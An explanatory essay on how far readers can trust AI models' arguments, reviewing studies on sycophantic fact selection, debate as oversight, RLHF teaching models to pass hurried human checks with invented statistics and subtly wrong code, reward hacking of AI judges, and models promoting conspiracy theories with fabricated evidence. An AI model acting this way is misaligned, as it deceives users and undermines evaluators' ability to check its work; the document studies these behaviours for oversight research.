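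Knowing about the selection helps, but it doesn't protect a reader completely. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reasoned perfectly from what they knew. In each of 100 rounds, a user stated an opinion and a chatbot looked at two relevant facts, which were as weak as the considerations in the example above. It reported either one at random or the one that best supported the user's opinion. The more often it selected facts to support the user, the more often unsuspecting users became 99% sure of something false. Suspicious users made this mistake less often, but selection still made it more common among them. A chatbot that could only report true facts misled suspicious users more than one that could make things up, probably because inventions are easier to notice.

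### Whose conclusion is the model arguing for?

The owner of box B chose the clever arguer's conclusion, just as a shop chooses a chatbot's conclusion by telling it to recommend the shop's own brand. The chatbot will give much the same reasons whatever the customer thinks, so the customer can't tell that the reasons were selected by comparing answers, and has to find out who gave the chatbot its instructions.

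A model that argues for whatever the user favors is easier to detect, because the user can start a new conversation and claim to lean the other way. An impartial adviser would raise the same points both times. Conlon and Schwardmann ran a similar test, sending the chatbot 60 standard messages, with two opposite leanings for each of 30 decisions. Its first replies were 23 percentage points more likely to include a consideration that supported the stated leaning. Asking both ways also gives the user two lists of points, which together are likely to cover more of the evidence than either one.

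Such a model's agreement is not independent support. If a user has a hunch that a job is right for her, and the model then finds three reasons to take it, her hunch has determined which reasons she sees. The reasons may still be good, but the fact that they all favor the job adds little support for taking it.

Models sometimes change sides to suit an audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models which side of moral and other contested questions they would prefer to defend. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with a model's earlier answers, the model often chose the judge's side, though it rarely changed sides when they gave no description.

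The AI model that judged the models found them more persuasive when they defended their original answers. But another AI model, asked to compare individual arguments, rated those for the opposite side as clearer and better supported by evidence. A well-presented list of arguments is therefore a poor sign that a model would give the same answer to someone with different opinions.

### How much should a reader discount?

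A likelihood ratio of 1.19 is low but still above 1. The blogger dkl9 (2023) explains in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing case takes work, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims. In the example, the arguer fails to find three favorable points for 17% of false claims but only 1% of true ones.

A reader can learn more by asking for more favorable points. If the reader asks for six, the arguer can supply them for 63% of true claims and 17% of false ones, so getting all six should raise the reader's belief to 79%. A weak case from a capable arguer is evidence against the conclusion. For example, an arguer who wants to show three favorable points and can find only two reveals that the other eight are unfavorable, and the reader's belief should fall to 8%.

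The discount also grows with the number of considerations the arguer can choose from. If there were twenty instead of ten, almost any false claim would have three points in its favor, and the ratio would be below 1.01. Language models have learned from so much text that they can usually find three points in favor of almost anything. If a model is choosing points to please, a short list from it is weaker evidence than the same list from a person who knows less.

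Yudkowsky warns that readers can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and have taken a side, so they probably already know the best points for their own side and have no reason to imagine that the speaker is hiding many more. His advice to beware of filtered arguments is for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side.

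The example shows why prior knowledge matters. Suppose a reader already knows seven of the ten considerations, three for the claim and four against, and so is 40% confident in it. An arguer then presents the remaining three, all favorable. The arguer has nothing left to hide, so these points count at full strength and the reader's confidence should rise to 69%, even though the arguer would have kept quiet about unfavorable ones.

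Few readers know a subject this well, and those who feel confident may be wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models had relatively less success with false claims when people were already confident of the truth. False claims were as persuasive as true ones to people who were unsure. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

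### Hearing the other side

Courts deal with clever arguers by hearing one on each side. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and either the prosecution or the defense has a motive to present each piece of evidence.

In the example of ten considerations, the reader sees all ten if both arguers present everything that helps them. If seven favor the claim and three oppose it, the reader should then be 84% confident, just as if an impartial adviser had listed them.

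Debate works less well if each side may present only three points. Usually both sides can find three, and the reader should then go back to 50% confidence in the claim. That is better than being misled into 77% confidence, but the reader learns something only when one side cannot find three. If the opponent finds only two, the reader should be 92% confident that the claim is true. A debate therefore needs to be long enough for the weaker side to run out of points, or the reader needs some way to tell strong points from weak ones.

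Yudkowsky adds that many real problems have more than two sides. Two people arguing over whether to build a road or a railway may never mention that the town could do without either. Two copies of one model could likewise miss a consideration that neither has learned.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

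Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one model. In most of these experiments, they assign that model the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But ordinary chatbots don't argue for wrong answers half the time, so consultancy experiments can show how badly a one-sided case can mislead people, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

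Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Human judges answered up to 88% of questions about the passage correctly, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive. This setting suits debate well because each debater can reveal evidence that the other would prefer to leave out. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves.

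Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade masks block particles less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser for three rounds and judged the claim again. The models had relevant scientific sources and cited them.

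Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. That small average drop understates how persuasive the advisers were. Of the 140 sessions in which a participant began with the right answer and the adviser was assigned the wrong one, only 49% ended with the right answer. Debate helped both participants with mainstream views and skeptics, but its advantage over a single adviser was clear only for the mainstream group. For the skeptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could have been chance.

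In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate corrected many mistakes, but the judges still did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

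Pooling several people's verdicts and giving confident people more weight helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

### When debate fails

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

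Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, which was free to agree, commented on it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings they tested, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

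The judges in those two pairings also checked less often for themselves. Among verdicts that turned out to be correct, the judge in one pairing had done its own checking in at least 67% without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues write that such judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of as a claim to verify. A second arguer helps little if the judge only notes that the two disagree.

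In the same experiments, the critic's first comment gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This suggests that people who use chatbots could ask a second model for one critique and check what it points out. Magnus objected that asking a second chatbot is little better than asking the first one again, but that objection applies to taking the second chatbot's word. If the critique mentions that three people resigned from the post, a user can call the company and ask.

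Having models argue opposing sides may not be the best approach even where it works. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work together to resolve their disagreement. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts with the cooperative procedure in 10 of 12 conditions. This fits Yudkowsky's view that two clever arguers are almost, but not quite, as good as one person who is curious about the answer.

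Developers can also use debate during training, so that a model has to satisfy a judge that has also seen the opposing arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%.

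The critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge was biased toward long answers. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain what was wrong with a solution.

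## Does training for approval teach models to pass a reader's check when they are wrong?

The debunking argument against a model's arguments depends on the insensitive-check premise, which says that the reader's check would have passed the model's argument whether or not it was sound. This premise would be more plausible if training for approval taught models to make the mistakes that readers miss. Wen and colleagues were the first to test this directly on people.

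### Judging answers against the clock

In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

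In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues trained the passage model with two different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about passages. The other had learned which answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students also relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

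| | Passages, verdicts on arguments | Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in this rate doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

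Laziness doesn't explain the increase either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes with the trained model.

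### How the wrong answers got through

Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up statistics. One evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In another case, it argued that some characters in a science-fiction story were aliens when they were robots, and it supported this with lines that an evaluator would have found in the story.

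The trained model also argued more consistently. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model's errors about cause and effect were subtler than the original's, which were often obvious.

The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. And they contained fewer of the errors students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

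Training can remove the mistakes that a reader's check catches and leave the others, just as correcting sums by casting out nines leaves the errors that the method misses. If training has removed only the usual signs of a bad argument, a reader who sees no contradictions or obvious errors may wrongly conclude that the argument is good.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained other versions rewarded only for correct answers. They tested these on 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false approval rate increased much less than before. So how convincing a model's wrong answers become depends partly on what its training rewards.

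In this version, the model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its arguments about passages were often unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Being unsure is better than confidently agreeing with a bad argument, but it doesn't help when the answer is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) similarly found, in grade-school mathematics, a tension between how well a model performs and how easily people can judge its solutions. Readers who can't follow a model's reasoning have to take its word, even when it is right.

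Another way to change the reward is to collect ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with the simulated shop in *RLHS*. When simulated customers rated the advice before knowing how their purchase turned out, training raised their satisfaction but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. When they rated it after learning whether the product had the feature they needed, training raised both their satisfaction and their actual benefit. This experiment is about the model's testimony rather than its arguments, but it also suggests that training produces less misleading models when the reward depends on whether the answer was right.

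### How much is approval worth?

The false approval rate shows how much a reader's check is worth, provided we also know how often the check passes correct answers. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of correct answers, both before and after training. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Under the first passage reward, an evaluator who starts at even odds and then approves an answer should believe it is correct with probability

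0.80 / (0.80 + 0.410) = 66% before training, and

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.651) = 55% after training.

The likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 1.95 to 1.23. On the same assumption, the evaluator's confidence falls from 63% to 53% under the second passage reward, and from 73% to 63% for programs. Rejection also becomes less informative. Under the first reward, the chance that a rejected answer is correct rises from 25% to 36%.

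The assumed 80% is probably too high for the first reward. After training with that reward, evaluators' overall error rate was 58.5%. If they approved 80% of correct answers and 65.1% of all wrong ones, the model would have had to be wrong about 85% of the time, which is hard to believe when it had only two answers to choose from. The approval rate for correct answers was probably lower partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disapproval. If that rate were also 65.1%, approval would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

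Even without any further training, an imperfect check is worth less on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for a check that accepts every correct solution and a share ε of wrong ones. If each attempt by the model has a probability α of being correct, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If a check accepts 5% of wrong solutions (ε = 5%), about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong when the model solves the problem half the time, but 49% are wrong when it solves the problem one time in twenty. People who examined accepted solutions in that study found that 28% were false positives on problems that needed relatively few attempts and 49% on problems that needed the most. A user who keeps regenerating an answer until it looks right takes the same risk.

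### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the results depend on serious bugs. In the code for the passage questions, they found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. The model in training received only the first 480 or so tokens, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases.

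A model in that position can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and justifying that choice.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall.

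This is a serious objection to using the passage results as evidence about ordinary training, because developers normally let a model read the document it is answering questions about. However, Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model was in the 28% of cases where it was still wrong. The corrected model was more reliable, but checking its answers may still have helped readers little. If evaluators had approved 70.2% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones, for example, their approval would have raised the chance that an answer was correct only from 72% to 75%.

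The programming results are less vulnerable, though the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they meant the reward model to be flawed, because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They add that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. The first point is a fair defense of hiding the passage from the reward model, which stands in for a hurried human, but a weaker defense of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

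The dispute is about how often normal training would produce such arguments. The human results still show that people can be worse at spotting wrong answers when a model has learned to argue plausibly, even when they have the relevant passage. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model also learned to write wrong solutions that its judge accepted, and a missing passage can't explain that result. But the judge was another AI model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept them.

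### Persuasion and accuracy

Developers or their customers may also want a model to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how accuracy changes as models become more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals, assessed more than 466,000 claims. The table shows changes in percentage points.

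| Change to the model | Persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a reward model expects to persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling the model to use invented information | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

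The reward model in the first row learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This resembles training for approval, but the drop in accuracy was small. The drop for GPT-4o was much larger, but OpenAI had changed the model in ways outsiders couldn't see, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

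The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of them were rated accurate instead of 78%. But falsehood does not seem to be what made the models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive.

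The debunker only needs false claims to be about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

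The number of claims may be part of the problem. Chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener had about 23 seconds for each claim. When the researchers made a chatbot write at human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

These listeners were having a conversation, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes or paid them for finding any. The results show that ordinary reading gives little protection against false claims, but they may not apply to readers who stop to look things up. Persuasiveness can also help correct false beliefs, since chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them.

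### When a model's reasons don't match its choices

A reader may suspect that an argument had nothing to do with the model's decision, even if the argument survives a careful check. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's question of whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. AI judges sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage reason about avoiding punishment, those at stage 4 about rules and social order, and those at the highest about universal principles.

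The judges placed 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of typical human answers. Some models gave lofty justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues suggest that this is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that the stages describe.

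The evidence for this is mixed. Overall, the models' reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The type of training had no significant effect on the stage of a model's answers, so the study doesn't establish that training for approval caused the pattern. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their actions. Someone can appeal to universal principles either for or against stealing the drug, so a high-stage reason and a supposedly low-stage choice need not conflict.

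Even a real mismatch would not make the argument bad. Suppose a model argues that the man should steal the drug because a life matters more than property, but chooses not to steal it when it has to decide for him. A reader can still ask whether a life matters more than property, and whether that justifies theft. A doctor who smokes can likewise give a sound argument against smoking. The mismatch is a good reason not to predict what the model will do from its stated principles, which matters to anyone who plans to let it make decisions.

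If a model's justification doesn't support its conclusion, the argument is flawed, and a reader can find that flaw in the text without knowing anything about the model's training.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models' arguments hold up under questioning. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas and, where they could, separated the reasoning before each verdict from the justification after it. For every model they could compare, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least 20% of the dilemmas. For example, a model might reason from consequences and then justify its verdict by citing a rule.

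A judge model then asked questions suited to each type of argument, such as whether the two cases in an analogy are really alike. Models generally defended their justifications well, even though they had often used a different type of argument to reach their verdicts. They defended their original reasoning even better, so readers may be seeing the weaker of the two arguments. AI models scored the answers and may share the preferences of the models they were judging, but a human reader can ask the same questions.

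### When should readers distrust their own checks?

A model's training history gives readers a reason to distrust their own check only if there is also evidence that the check fails for similar people doing a similar task in a similar amount of time. Someone who spends three minutes on a chatbot's account of a long report is in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, so finding the argument convincing is little evidence that it is right.

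Searching the report for the quotations would expose invented ones, but the reader would have to read the surrounding pages to catch real quotations that mislead. Similarly, a programmer who has run two simple tests on a model's code has good reason to run more, especially on unusual inputs. The experiments give no reason for doubt to someone who has multiplied the factors in reply B, since none of them tested readers on a complete calculation that they could do themselves.

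Most serious readers are somewhere in between. A historian with a free afternoon and a good library has more time, knowledge and sources than anyone in these experiments. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, but they recommend that future studies do.

Their models had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were far less capable than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find. A debunker who wants the historian to distrust a careful check of a current model's argument would need an experiment in which historians with similar time and sources approved many of that model's bad arguments.

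## Are people moved by a model's arguments or by its standing, and do true arguments win?

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved many wrong answers, but their verdicts don't show what convinced them. Some may have followed the model's reasoning and missed a flaw, while others may have believed a statistic because a capable machine had stated it. Other researchers have tried to separate these influences by varying who seems to be speaking or whether the speaker tells the truth.

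Such experiments measure what persuades people, not what gives them good reason to believe. A reader may believe reply B without checking it, or check it and still refuse to believe a chatbot. Even if every participant ignored an argument's source, they might all be wrong to do so. But the experiments can help show whether people who believe a model's argument are still relying on the model's word.

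### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

The simplest test is to keep the words the same and change the supposed author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message in favor of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

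Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how much their support changed or how accurate they thought the message was. Support rose about 1 point more with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and older participants responded less favorably to the AI label.

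*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for conversations. GPT-4o argued with 955 people against either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief of theirs that most experts reject. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or as an "expert" made no significant difference.

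Boissin and colleagues never said outright that the expert was human. Among participants who talked to the "expert", 45% later wrote something that showed they took it for a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues also calculated that their data favored a simple statistical model that ignored the label over a fuller one by a factor of about 518,000. But the fuller model also included the chatbot's conversational style and several combinations of factors, so that number is evidence against including all of them together, not just the label.

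The label mattered a good deal in a later experiment. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) studied 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic, and in two of the three groups Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. It hardly changed in the third group, who chatted about the fire department instead.

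Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening. The imaginary person was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, so medical expertise doesn't explain the difference. Participants did rate the "person" as more neutral than the AI, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for 3.9 points of the difference. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called their partner neutral because they had already been persuaded.

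There are other reasons for caution. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, so those who remained in the "human" group may have been more gullible. They also had a model rewrite the messages in both groups to sound human, and the occasional spelling mistakes it added may have seemed odd coming from an AI. Still, the conflict with Boissin and colleagues may be real. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots.

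Participants had little chance to check what the AI told them about the pandemic, so it may have been reasonable to discount an argument because it came from an AI. If people ignore the label, that doesn't show they judged the argument on its merits. Gallegos and colleagues used labels that both described the author as an expert, so someone who trusts experts would have responded to both in the same way.

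### Does it matter how often the model has been right?

A label gives little information about how reliable a source is. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gave 420 students better evidence by letting them see a model succeed or fail. The students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then received advice on five of them. Some had a conversation with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer. Others received bare testimony, like reply A, in a message that stated only "The correct answer is" followed by one of the two options.

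For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model always took the wrong side. The bare statement changed 17% of the students' answers, and the conversation changed 42%. Argument was therefore much more persuasive than bare assertion, even though the model was arguing for a false answer.

The next table shows how often the model won on the fifth question, depending on whether it had been right about the first four and whether the researchers had revealed the correct answers along the way.

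| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Bare statement, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Bare statement, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Among students who had a conversation with the model, its record made a large difference when they knew it. The record would have made no difference if they had judged the last argument purely on its merits, so they were relying partly on trust in the model even while it gave them reasons. That is sensible for someone who can't follow the physics. But when the researchers didn't reveal the answers, four bad arguments in a row did not reduce the model's influence.

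A model's flattery, as well as its arguments, may help it win. Across this and three similar experiments, models that flattered a participant in their first message were more likely to win, even after the researchers allowed for what the participant had written first. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### What happens when the model makes things up?

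Much of the persuasion seems to come from evidence. *Just the facts* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories with 1,297 people under eight conditions. The conversations still reduced belief when the model announced that it wanted to change people's minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence.

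This is good news only if people can tell real evidence from invented evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. In every experiment except the third, the researchers let the model invent evidence. An automated fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

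The table shows how many points belief moved in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, and how many of the model's claims supporting the theory were false. Each of the first three rows is a separate experiment, and the last three rows all come from a fourth experiment.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
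| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. But arguments against the theories caused more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

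Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced its power to promote the theories by about 60%, but only slightly reduced its power to argue against them. Its power to promote them fell for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so. It often started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

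Much of the model's power to mislead therefore depended on being free to make things up. One participant in the second experiment put the chance that the government uses "chemtrails" to control behavior at 49%, then at 99% after GPT-4o supported the idea with fabricated evidence. The fabrications were testimonial premises. Someone who reacts like this may have followed the argument closely and reasoned well from evidence that didn't exist.

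In the labelling experiments, readers may respond to an argument in the same way whether they are told that an AI or an expert wrote it. This doesn't show that they are judging the argument alone, because if they believe its facts without looking them up, they are still relying on whoever supplied those facts.

Even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the average for all conversations, so invented claims don't fully explain the effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, which looking up each fact would not have exposed. The newer models also show no simple link between false claims and persuasion. Claude made far fewer than Gemini but raised belief in the theories by more.

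### Refusal and correction

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which tried to promote conspiracy theories in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. The participants who talked to GPT-5.2 were better off because it rarely lied, not because they were better than the others at spotting lies.

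For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory. They first told these participants that the AI might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in a new conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its original level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure afterward.

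The disclosure was an undercutting defeater, so by itself it should have returned people to roughly what they believed before the conversation. Their belief fell below that level, which suggests that the rebuttals gave them new reasons for doubt, or that they took the model's need to invent evidence as a sign that real evidence was lacking. Everyone received both the disclosure and the rebuttals, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants may also have been taking a model's word again when they accepted the corrections from GPT-4o, the same model that had misled people in the second experiment.

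People were more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it, though nobody published the posts. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when they might spread something false.

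### Do true claims have an advantage?

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because people who are unsure about one may know few relevant facts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also compares true and false claims, but on questions that people can partly work out for themselves. In its last experiment, either GPT-5 or another participant tried to talk people out of an answer they were confident about.

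Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. Its 15-point advantage for truth could be due to chance, and so could the difference between that and the humans' 32-point advantage. People did worst, at 26%, when they defended a false answer they had earlier rejected. They may find it hard to argue for something they think is wrong, whereas a model can argue fluently for either side.

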